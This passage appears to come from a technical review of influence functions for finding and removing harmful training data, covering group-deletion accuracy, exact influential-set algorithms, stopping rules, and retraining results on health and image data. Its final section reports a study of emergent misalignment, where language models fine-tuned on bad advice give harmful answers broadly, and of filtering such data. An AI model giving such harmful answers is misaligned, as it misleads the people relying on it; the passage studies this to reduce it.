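Adding up scores works better on real data than these small cases suggest. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) fitted penalised logistic regression to five datasets with between 1,800 and 55,000 training examples each: hospital readmissions, spam emails, pictures of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and texts about chemicals and diseases.

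To try to make the approximation fail, they built 1,700 groups for each dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. In some groups, the examples shared a feature value or had similar features or gradients. Other groups were drawn at random, either from one class or from all classes, and others contained examples with large influence in the same direction. They then deleted each group, refitted the model and compared the result with the sum of the group's influence scores.

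The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, even though the predictions were often far too small. Part of this agreement probably comes from the wide range of group sizes, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. The predictions may therefore be less reliable for comparing groups of the same size than the correlations suggest.

Koh and colleagues attribute the underestimates to the curvature error described earlier, which arises because the influence formula keeps the deleted group in the Hessian. The Newton step leaves the group out, and its predictions came close to the retraining results in most of their tests. For $c$ copies of one example, the Newton step predicts a change $1/(1-ch)$ times as large as the summed scores do. But Rubinstein and Hopkins note that it needs a new inverse Hessian for each set, which makes it inconvenient for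 ranking many sets.

The one exception to the underestimation was that the summed scores did not consistently underestimate how much removing a harmful group lowers test loss. The scores omit the change in curvature, which makes the predicted benefit too small, as with the three copies. They also omit the flattening of the test loss near its minimum, which makes the predicted benefit too large, as with the two 9s. Because these errors oppose each other, an analyst can't treat the summed scores as a cautious estimate of the improvement.

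The high correlations are not guaranteed either. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups. They did not explain why the two agree so much better on real datasets.

### Finding the most influential set

One way to account for interactions is to delete the top-ranked example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again and repeat. Hu and colleagues compared this with deleting from a single ranking, using linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. By rescoring, they found sets with larger effects at every set size they tried.

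Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for linear regression in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. They asked whether dropping less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of a coefficient, and the only method that passed all their tests was removing one example at a time. But this method can't undo an early choice. In the example with three copies, it removes the −5 first, so if it can remove only three examples, it can't find the best three to remove.

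Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve this problem exactly for one coefficient in a least-squares regression. Let $r_i$ be the residual of example $i$, its label minus its prediction. Deleting a set $S$ raises the slope by

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} c_i}, \qquad w_i=-x_i r_i,\quad c_i=x_i^2$$

The numerator is the sum of the deleted examples' pulls on the slope, $w_i$, and the denominator is the curvature that remains once their contributions, $c_i$, are removed. Deleting a set can have a large effect because its pulls are strong or because little curvature remains. The algorithm scores each example as $w_i+\eta c_i$ and selects the $k$ highest. It then sets $\eta$ to the rise in slope that deleting those examples would cause, and repeats both steps until the selection stops changing.

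With $k=3$ and $\eta=0$, the algorithm first selects the −5 and two copies. Removing them would raise the slope by 0.228. With $\eta=0.228$, each copy scores 7.1 and the −5 scores 5.3, so the algorithm switches to the three copies. Removing these raises the slope by 0.396. The next round selects them again, and the search ends.

Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this procedure always finds a best set of the chosen size, as long as some curvature remains no matter which set of that size is deleted. It matched an exhaustive search in more than 10,000 simulated datasets for each of their designs. Choosing 100,000 of a million observations took less than 0.2 seconds.

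They also applied it to seven trials of microcredit, which is small loans to poor households. In two of the trials, deleting a single observation reverses the sign of the estimated average effect, and 15 deletions are enough in all seven. The best sets were often not nested, meaning that the best set of one size did not contain the best smaller set. This also happens with the three copies, where the best pair to delete is the −5 and one copy, but the best three do not include the −5. A single ranked list therefore can't give the best set of every size.

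The guarantee doesn't extend to the models that matter most here. A regression with several features fits the formula only after the analyst has removed the other features' contributions, and logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind. Someone cleaning data also wants the lowest possible validation loss, whereas the algorithm moves a coefficient as far as possible, which can take it past the value that minimises that loss. Konrad and Kuschnig describe the sets as "diagnostic rather than prescriptive", because an influential set may contain errors, an unusual subgroup or a real scientific finding.

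### When to stop

Most filters still delete from the top of a ranking, and they differ in how they decide where to stop.

| Stopping rule | Refits needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction | one | deletes the same share however clean the data are |
| Zero threshold | one | can delete half of a clean dataset |
| Search on validation data | one per fraction and split | can fit the choice to chance features of the validation data |
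| Repeated removal with rescoring | one per round, plus new scores | cannot undo early mistakes |

Removing a fixed fraction of examples is easy to report and plan for. Huang and colleagues use 1% as their default, but they chose it to test how fragile a conclusion is, not to estimate how many records are bad. In data cleaning, a fixed fraction makes most sense when it reflects how many records a person has time to check.

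The zero threshold deletes every example whose removal the scores predict will help. It deletes exactly the right four examples in the case with three copies. But with labels 1, 2, 9 and 9, it deletes both 9s, when deleting one would be better. It also deletes correct examples from clean data, because influence values usually sum to zero.

Rescoring accounts for the examples already removed, but the new scores can still have the wrong sign. After one 9 is deleted, the influence formula predicts that deleting the other will lower the loss by 3.33, but doing so raises it by 1.25. An analyst should therefore stop removing examples when the refitted model's loss stops falling on validation data not used for scoring, even if the scores still predict an improvement.

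Removing one example at a time is slow for large datasets. Deleting 10% of the dengue records this way would take almost 3,000 rounds. Deleting 1% of the original records per round would take ten rounds, or 250 scoring fits with the 25 cross-validation runs per round described earlier. Larger batches bring back the problem of interactions between examples, so it helps to find duplicates first and treat each group of copies as one unit.

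### A search that chose anything from 2.5% to 45%

Valeriano and colleagues use validation data to choose what fraction of the examples to delete. They first try deleting 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Then they repeatedly try the midpoints between the best fraction so far and its neighbours on either side. If 10% is best, for example, they try 5% and 15% next. They stop when the results differ too little or the midpoint becomes too small. They average each result over the five random splits described earlier.

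These are the fractions the search selected with influence scores. The two columns are for two ways of deciding when the final classifier should make no prediction.

| Training set | Declining when confidence is low | Declining when several models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue hospitalisation | 5% | 2.5% |
| Specialist consultations | 2.5% | 40.6% |
| Severe COVID-19 | 45% | 5% |
| Lymphography | 5% | none |
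| Heart disease | none | none |
| Biological response of molecules | none | 2.5% |

For the consultation data, the choice jumped from 2.5% to 40.6% when only the rule for declining predictions changed. These percentages therefore can't be estimates of how many records are harmful. They depend on what the search minimises, which is not the validation loss but

$$4(1-F_1)+R+(1-C)$$

Here $F_1$ is a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight, $R$ is the share of predictions the model declines to make, and $C$ is its average confidence. The second rule replaces confidence with a measure of agreement between models. A rise of 0.1 in $C$ offsets a fall of 0.025 in $F_1$, so the first rule can select a filter that makes the classifier more confident but its predictions slightly worse. An analyst who only wants a lower validation loss should compare filters by that loss instead.

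The exact percentages are also more precise than the search can justify. Valeriano and colleagues tried 50 fractions on the COVID-19 data, with instance hardness as the score. The cost fell at first, then fluctuated as they deleted more. When several fractions perform about equally well, the smallest is the safest choice because it discards the least information.

At every step, they delete the same percentage of each class. This guards against a problem that Koh and colleagues saw in the texts about chemicals and diseases, which were labelled by automatic rules that each gave only positive or only negative labels. Deleting all the examples labelled by a rule that covered many of them changed the class balance, which improved predictions for one class and worsened them for the other. But if 10% of the positive labels are wrong and all the negative ones are right, removing 10% of each class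 throws away correct negative examples.

Valeriano and colleagues score the examples only once and leave repeated rescoring to future work.

### Choosing a remedy

Deletion suits accidental duplicates and records too corrupted to repair. Deleting other records often wastes data, because a patient's record may have correct and useful features even if its label is wrong.

**Down-weighting** keeps an example in the training set but reduces its effect on the fit. Influence values are most accurate for small changes in weight, so they suit down-weighting better than deletion. With labels 1, 2, 9 and 9 and a validation label of 3, giving each 9 a quarter of its normal weight moves the weighted mean to exactly 3 and the loss to zero, which no deletion can achieve. The danger is that an analyst who sets a weight for every example can overfit the validation set.

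Nahin and colleagues argue for changing weights because changing the weights of several examples together can help when no single deletion can. Suppose that up-weighting one example helps class A by 3 units and harms class B by 1, while up-weighting another helps B by 3 and harms A by 1. Up-weighting both helps each class by 2. No such combination exists in the eight-patient model, because every change in weights just moves one predicted probability up or down, which helps one class and harms the other.

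Relabelling is the best remedy when someone can establish the correct label. Its estimated effect is the record's influence value with the new label minus its value with the old one, divided by $n$. If one of the two negative patients turns out to be positive, the estimate for the positive validation patient is $(-0.33-1.0)/8$, or −0.167. Refitting gives −0.154, compared with −0.134 for deleting the patient. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* proposes updating the parameters directly after a label repair to avoid retraining, but leaves this to future work. A small logistic regression is quick enough to refit without this shortcut.

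A new label needs evidence from outside the model, such as the patient's file or a second opinion. Flipping labels based on influence scores alone would mislabel unusual patients whose records were correct.

**Human review** takes the most time, but it is the only one of these remedies that can establish why a record looks harmful. Koh and Liang used influence to decide which records to check first. They flipped the labels of 10% of about 4,100 training emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a reviewer who corrected any wrong labels among the emails checked. Starting with the emails that had the largest self-influence repaired the dataset in fewer checks than starting with those that had the highest training loss or checking in random order.

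Real reviewers will also come across many correct records. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) takes two datasets with some flipped labels and lists the ten training examples most harmful to one misclassified test image in each. All ten had flipped labels in the handwritten digits dataset, but only three did in the chest X-ray dataset, where the rest included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. Since 20% of the X-ray labels had been flipped, ten scans picked at random would include at least three with flipped labels about a third of the time. Deleting all ten scans automatically would have removed seven correctly labelled ones, some of them perhaps the only examples of their kind.

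In medicine, a sensible default is therefore to send the top of the list to someone who knows the data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a paper on the effects of removing groups, warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples and recommends expert oversight in sensitive settings. Konrad and Kuschnig advise looking especially for duplicates, unusual combinations of features and records from a common source. A reviewer who sees such records together can spot a faulty import or a badly calibrated machine that would be hard to recognise from a single record.

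## Whether removing flagged examples improves the model

Flagging examples is useful only if a model trained without them predicts new cases better. Testing this requires retraining the model and evaluating it on data that wasn't used to compute the influence scores. In some experiments, researchers deliberately change some of the labels, so they know which examples are wrong. In others, they use the data unaltered and don't know how many examples are bad, if any. Influence scores do much better on deliberate errors than on unaltered data, but deliberate errors are also easier to find.

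### Planted label errors

In the spam experiment described in the previous section, Koh and Liang deliberately flipped about 415 labels. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips, and tracked the share of wrong labels found and the accuracy on 1,035 test emails. Self-influence did better than training loss and random order, but they published the results only as curves.

In logistic regression, the size of an example's self-influence is

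$$(p_i-y_i)^2\; x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

Training loss depends only on the prediction error, so self-influence can improve on it only through the second factor, which is large for emails with unusual words. Suppose two emails are mislabelled, and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.10 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Their losses are 2.30 and 0.92, so a ranking by loss puts the first email higher. But if the second factor is 50 for the first email and 2,000 for the second, which contains words that few emails share, their self-influences are 40.5 and 720. Fitting has adjusted the weights on the second email's rare words to suit the wrong label, which lowers its loss and makes the error harder to find by loss alone.

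The same factor also moves correctly labelled emails with rare words up the list. That did no harm here because the simulated reviewer changed only the wrong labels. Automatic deletion would have removed the correctly labelled emails too.

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, from February 2026, studies label errors confined to one class. In the digit experiment, the researchers trained a small convolutional network on 11,791 images of 4s and 9s, with 20% of the 9s relabelled as 4s. They then averaged each training image's influence over the test images the network misclassified. A cut-off of 0.5 flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.4% of the others, so about 96% of the images above the cut-off were mislabelled.

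This is close to a best case, because the errors are all in the same direction and probably caused many of the model's mistakes that the researchers used to look for them.

Flipped labels were harder to detect in the chest X-rays. The researchers flipped 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and trained a much larger network, using only the Hessian of its last layer. Flipped scans again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped with those of the other scans. As mentioned in the previous section, only three of the ten most harmful scans had flipped labels, compared with all ten of the most harmful digits. But because only positive labels were flipped, fewer than 20% of all the labels were wrong. If half of the scans were positive, 10% of the labels were wrong, and ten random scans would include three or more flipped ones about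 7% of the time, rather than the third of the time calculated earlier for 20%. The ranking may well have beaten chance, but a single test image is weak evidence. Neither experiment retrained the network without the flagged images, so they tested detection but not whether removing those images would improve the predictions.

Measuring influence on each class separately can make error detection more reliable. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, added random label errors to text and computer-code datasets and fine-tuned BERT-type language models on them. They measured each training example's influence on clean examples of each class in turn and kept the most harmful score. With three of the four influence measures they tried, this found errors more accurately and with less variation than averaging over the classes. Their explanation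 is that in a confident network, examples from different classes have nearly unrelated gradients, so their influence on each other is small and as likely to be positive as negative. Averaging over all classes therefore adds noise to the main sign of a wrong label, which is harm to the example's true class.

This rule is almost the reverse of Nahin and colleagues' idea that the best candidates for deletion harm every class. In the eight-patient model, it gives all eight patients the same score of +1.0, because each harms one class by that amount. The equal scores remove the bias against the minority class but give no reason to check one patient before another. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments also measured only how many errors the scores found, not the effect of removing them.

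### Six health datasets with and without the filter

Valeriano and colleagues tested the filter on data with no planted errors. They used the search described in the previous section to choose what share of each dataset's training records to delete, then fitted XGBoost to the rest and tested it on separate data. The dengue test patients came from the following year, and the COVID-19 test patients came from another hospital. The other four test sets were random splits.

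The table leaves out their step of rejecting uncertain predictions, so the rows for a dataset differ only in the filter. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are right, and recall is the share of a class's members that the model identifies. Where the two searches led to different amounts of filtering, the table shows both.

| Training set | Deleted | Precision, negative | Precision, positive | Recall, negative | Recall, positive |
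|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue hospitalisation | nothing | 0.882 | 0.664 | 0.716 | 0.855 |
| | 2.5% | 0.881 | 0.664 | 0.716 | 0.853 |
| | 5% | 0.880 | 0.665 | 0.719 | 0.851 |
| Specialist consultations | nothing | 0.688 | 0.718 | 0.591 | 0.796 |
| | 2.5% | 0.693 | 0.725 | 0.605 | 0.796 |
| | 40.6% | 0.688 | 0.722 | 0.600 | 0.793 |
| Severe COVID-19 | nothing | 0.784 | 0.581 | 0.737 | 0.642 |
| | 5% | 0.772 | 0.577 | 0.746 | 0.612 |
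| | 45% | 0.746 | 0.681 | 0.873 | 0.478 |
| Lymphography | nothing | 0.600 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.556 |
| | 5% | 0.600 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.556 |
| Biological response of molecules | nothing | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| | 2.5% | 0.807 | 0.794 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Heart disease | nothing | 0.250 | 0.974 | 0.600 | 0.893 |

For heart disease, neither search removed any examples. For the other five datasets, 25 of the filtered models' 32 figures are within 0.01 of the unfiltered model's. Outside the COVID-19 data, the largest change is a rise of 0.014 in recall for consultation requests that doctors denied, or about 13 more correct predictions out of roughly 930.

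The consultation results also show why a filter should be compared with random deletion. Removing 40.6% of those records barely changed the model's performance. This could be because the scores identified worthless records, or because any 11,500 or so of the records would have been enough. Valeriano and colleagues did not test random deletion, so their results don't show which explanation is right. The tables also give no spread over repeated training runs, so changes of a few thousandths can't be interpreted.

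Removing 45% of the COVID-19 records made the classifier much worse at identifying patients who became severely ill. Of the 185 test patients, 67 did. The unfiltered classifier identified 43 of them and the filtered one only 32, so the share of severe cases missed rose from 36% to 52%. These errors matter most because the model is meant to help decide who can safely go to an ordinary ward instead of intensive care.

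Overall accuracy still rose, from 70.3% to 73.0%, because the filtered classifier got 16 more of the milder cases right. The $F_1$ measure used in the search barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.683. An analyst who checked only one of these figures would have missed the damage.

Valeriano and colleagues suggest that the filter removed hard cases that the classifier needed. Part of the drop could also come from the filtered model predicting severe illness less often. It did so for 47 patients, compared with 74 for the unfiltered model, even though their procedure balanced the classes before training in both cases. If that is the main change, lowering the probability threshold for predicting severe illness would recover some of the missed cases. Test log-loss, which does not depend on a threshold, would help to distinguish these explanations and is much closer to what influence values estimate.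 The published results include precision, recall and confidence, but not log-loss.

### Why the significance test cannot credit the filter

Valeriano and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for influence filtering on a combined measure of cost. They compared influence filtering plus rejection, hardness filtering plus rejection, and a plain model with neither. They used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether the rankings agree more than expected by chance. When the rejection rule used the classifier's confidence, the p-value was below 0.025, and follow-up tests found that all three methods differed. When the rule used disagreement between models, only the hardness method differed from the plain model.

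Both filtered methods therefore differ from the plain model in two ways, and most of the benefit from the influence version seems to come from rejection. On the dengue data, these are the results for patients who needed hospital treatment:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Hospitalised patients who got a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.664 | 0.855 | 100% |
| Influence filter only | 0.665 | 0.851 | 100% |
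| Rejection only | 0.744 | 0.914 | 83.2% |
| Both | 0.741 | 0.910 | 83.7% |

Adding the filter to rejection let through slightly more predictions and made them slightly less accurate. On the heart disease and molecule data, the search for the confidence-based method selected no influence filter, so the test's results for influence filtering with rejection on these two datasets come from rejection alone.

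Six datasets are also very few for this kind of test, as Valeriano and colleagues acknowledge. They followed up with a Wilcoxon test, using Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Even if one method wins on all six datasets, an exact two-sided Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.031. With three comparisons, Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, which gives 0.094. A difference could therefore be significant at the usual 5% level only with a one-sided test or some other departure from this calculation.

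### Scores from logistic regression, predictions from XGBoost

The influence scores come from a logistic regression, but the final classifier is an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of up to eight levels each. A record that harms one kind of model need not harm the other. For example, if both the youngest and the oldest patients are at high risk, a logistic regression with age as its only feature can't fit both groups, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall with age. If it rises, the model fits severe cases among young patients badly, so their gradients are large and their influence values tend to be far from zero. In folds where those values are positive, these cases rank among the most harmful. A decision tree, however, can separate the young patients with a single split, and it needs these records to estimate their risk.

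Valeriano and colleagues point out that influence scores depend on the model, and that a different final classifier might respond differently to the filter. They did not refit the logistic regression itself on the filtered data, which would be an informative check. If the logistic regression improved and XGBoost did not, the scores would be sound but would not transfer to XGBoost. If neither improved, either the scores would be wrong or deleting examples from this data would help little. The check would also test the direction of their published score, which is in doubt as discussed earlier, because a reversed ranking should make the logistic regression clearly worse.

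### Instance hardness as a rival

Instance hardness starts with an advantage in this comparison because Valeriano and colleagues average it over seven kinds of model, including gradient boosting, which is XGBoost's family. The next table gives recall averaged over the two classes, again with no rejection. The percentages in brackets are the shares deleted.

| Training set | No filter | Influence filter | Hardness filter |
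|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue hospitalisation | 0.786 | 0.785 (2.5%), 0.785 (5%) | 0.782 (10%), 0.775 (37.5%) |
| Specialist consultations | 0.694 | 0.701 (2.5%), 0.697 (40.6%) | 0.697 (5%), 0.695 (35%) |
| Severe COVID-19 | 0.690 | 0.679 (5%), 0.675 (45%) | 0.670 (5%), 0.682 (30.6%) |
| Lymphography | 0.751 | 0.751 (5%) | 0.818 (10%) |
| Heart disease | 0.746 | none chosen | 0.788 (0.6%) |
| Biological response of molecules | 0.792 | 0.795 (2.5%) | 0.786 (17.5%), 0.759 (38.7%) |

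On the four larger datasets, hardness filtering did no better than influence filtering, and the heaviest hardness filters lowered average recall on the dengue and molecule data. Hardness filtering looks clearly better only on lymphography and heart disease, which have the smallest test sets. The lymphography gain is five more correct predictions in one class and one fewer in the other, out of 46.

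The heart disease result is stranger, because deleting 0.6% of the 205 training patients removes only about one record, yet the model got seven more of the 89 test predictions right. The published precisions and recalls also imply that only five test patients belonged to the negative class, which is hard to reconcile with the 34% share of positives given for the dataset. When the classes are this unequal, the procedure discards random patients from the larger class before training, so removing one record may have improved the results only by changing which patients were discarded. Repeating the run with several random seeds would show whether the deleted record mattered.

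What hardness filtering did reliably was raise the classifier's confidence. On the COVID-19 data, the average confidence and the actual accuracy compare as follows:

| Training data | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 71.2% | 70.3% |
| 45% deleted by influence | 79.8% | 73.0% |
| 30.6% deleted by hardness | 93.6% | 69.7% |

The unfiltered model's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. After the hardness filter, average confidence was 94%, but the model was wrong about three times in ten. This is probably because the procedure calibrates the probabilities by cross-validation on the training data after the filter has removed the hard cases. New patients include hard cases, so the calibrated probabilities are too extreme.

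The cost function rewards confidence. The 0.224 rise in confidence counts for as much as a 0.056 rise in $F_1$, so a hardness filter can do better in the statistical comparison without making any more predictions correct. The filter also lifts more predictions above a fixed confidence threshold. For dengue, a threshold of 0.94 accepted 58% of the hospitalised patients without the filter and 90% with it, but precision fell from 0.843 to 0.714.

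Valeriano and colleagues recommend hardness over influence for practical use at this stage, partly because of its record in other applications, though they say it is not easy to favour either definitively. Neither filter has reliably improved predictions for every patient compared with leaving the data alone.

### Self-influence and hard examples

Self-influence scores don't reliably distinguish hard examples from wrong ones. In *TAKE*, Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026) describe a related problem with scores taken only at the end of training. By then the model fits clean, typical examples well, so their gradients are close to zero. Noisy and difficult examples still have large gradients, so they dominate the ranking.

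They prove a version of this for two groups of examples. Suppose every clean example's gradient has length at most $\epsilon$ and every noisy one's has length at least $\delta$. The average self-influence of the noisy group, taken as a positive size, then exceeds that of the clean group by at least

$$\frac{\delta^2-\kappa\epsilon^2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the Hessian's largest curvature and $\kappa$ is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. The bound is positive only if $\delta/\epsilon$ is greater than $\sqrt\kappa$. With a ratio of 10,000 between the curvatures, the noisy gradients would have to be at least 100 times as long as the clean ones, which is a stronger requirement than Vo and colleagues suggest when they call it mild.

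Ranking training examples by self-influence helps find errors because noisy examples appear near the top. But correctly labelled examples can also rank highly if they are unusual, such as a patient with a rare form of a disease. The model predicts both these and wrongly labelled examples badly, so both have large gradients, and self-influence alone can't distinguish them.

Vo and colleagues propose scoring examples by adding up information from all of training, with more weight on the early stages, because models tend to learn clean patterns before they memorise noise. At each of 20 checkpoints they measure the length of an example's gradient and take its reciprocal, so examples that the model fits well early get high scores. They use these scores to choose a very small set of synthetic texts to replace a large dataset. On a collection of news articles, a BERT model trained on texts chosen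 this way reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 78.3% using scores from the last checkpoint alone and 80.9% using no scores.

That experiment supports using more than one checkpoint, but it doesn't test deletion. The synthetic texts amount to 0.1% of the original dataset, and with so few texts it makes sense to concentrate on typical ones. A medical filter that favoured examples the model learns early would tend to discard examples from unusual patients, much as a filter that removes hard examples does.

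### Removing images from a network's training set

Retraining experiments on neural networks have given clearer gains, though over a shorter stretch of training than it might seem. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, redefined influence for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train networks, which updates the parameters after each small batch of examples. They compare an ordinary run with an otherwise identical run that skips one example. If that example appears once, at step $s$, the estimated difference in the final parameters after $T-1$ updates is

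$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx \frac{\eta_s}{b}\,Z_{T-1}Z_{T-2}\cdots Z_{s+1}\,g_i,\qquad Z_t=I-\eta_tH_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $b$ is the batch size, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch, and $g_i$ is the example's gradient at step $s$. Skipping the example changes the parameters by $\eta_s g_i/b$ immediately, and each later update multiplies the difference by $Z_t$. Multiplying the result by the validation gradient gives the estimated change in validation loss. The method needs no convex loss and no finished training, but it does need the parameters from every step it retraces.

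Hara and colleagues first checked their scores on training sets of 200 examples, small enough to repeat training without each one. For logistic regression, the average Kendall's $\tau$ between estimated and actual effects was 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for Koh and Liang's formula. For small networks, it was 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the test measured the effect of skipping an example in a limited number of SGD steps, whereas Koh and Liang's formula estimates the effect at the minimum.

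They then tried removing examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of 30 random splits, they held out 10,000 images for validation, trained a convolutional network on the rest, removed the images whose absence should lower the validation loss most, and measured errors on a separate test set. The error rate fell statistically significantly when they removed between 10 and 1,000 images from MNIST, or between 10 and 100 from CIFAR-10. Random removal and two outlier detectors gave no significant improvement. The older influence formula gave a significant but smaller improvement.

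The outlier detectors' failure is a useful result because one of them picked images that looked reasonable to delete, with noisy or vivid backgrounds. The influence method picked images with confusing shapes or backgrounds.

In the main test, however, Hara and colleagues trained normally for 19 passes through the data and left out the flagged images only in the twentieth. Influence scores for networks work best over such a short stretch, so the gains may not carry over to a network trained from scratch without the flagged images.

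### Filtering harmful advice from fine-tuning data

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues used influence to filter data for large language models. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful material starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each of their training sets contained 5,900 pieces of bad advice about cars, careers or education. Most experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

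They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model rate the answers. They used the share rated as misaligned in place of validation loss. They then computed which training examples pushed the model towards badly rated answers, using an approximation to the Hessian called EK-FAC, and retrained without some of those examples. They ran each setting 12 times, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data.

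They compared influence with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. These are the approximate results for career advice:

| 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| none | 45% |
| at random | almost unchanged |
| most influential | 40% |
| least influential | almost 55% |
| most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

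Here the most "influential" examples are those that most increase misalignment. Removing them reduced misalignment more than removing a random fifth of the examples, but four in ten answers were still misaligned. Every example in the set was bad advice, and those that remained were enough to produce most of the misalignment.

Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples by influence into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. Training on the most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth of the data, and training on the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rate generally fell from the most to the least influential group, though not at every step. Ranking by WildGuard's scores produced a similar but mostly weaker trend, while ranking by training loss or example length predicted very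 little.

Another experiment used a dataset of equal parts bad and good advice. WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice as more harmful than a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time; the figure for influence was 91.7%. Although WildGuard was more accurate, removing the fifth of the data with the highest influence left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the fifth that WildGuard ranked most harmful, because the bad examples that influence picked out did more damage.

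Some of the benefit may come from the model learning less in general. A model trained on only the least influential fifth of the career data also gave bad career advice less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. The scoring also used the evaluation questions, which could have exaggerated the gains, but the results were much the same when Paulo and colleagues computed the scores from half of the questions and evaluated on all of them.

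In the same study, influence scores carried over only partly from one model to another. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. When OLMo's training data was filtered with scores from Qwen or Llama models, the gap in results between removing the most and the least influential examples was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Even within the Qwen 2.5 family, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model recovered only half the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model, and scores from another family sometimes worked better. All these models are transformers fine-tuned on the same examples, so they have far more in common than logistic regression has with XGBoost.
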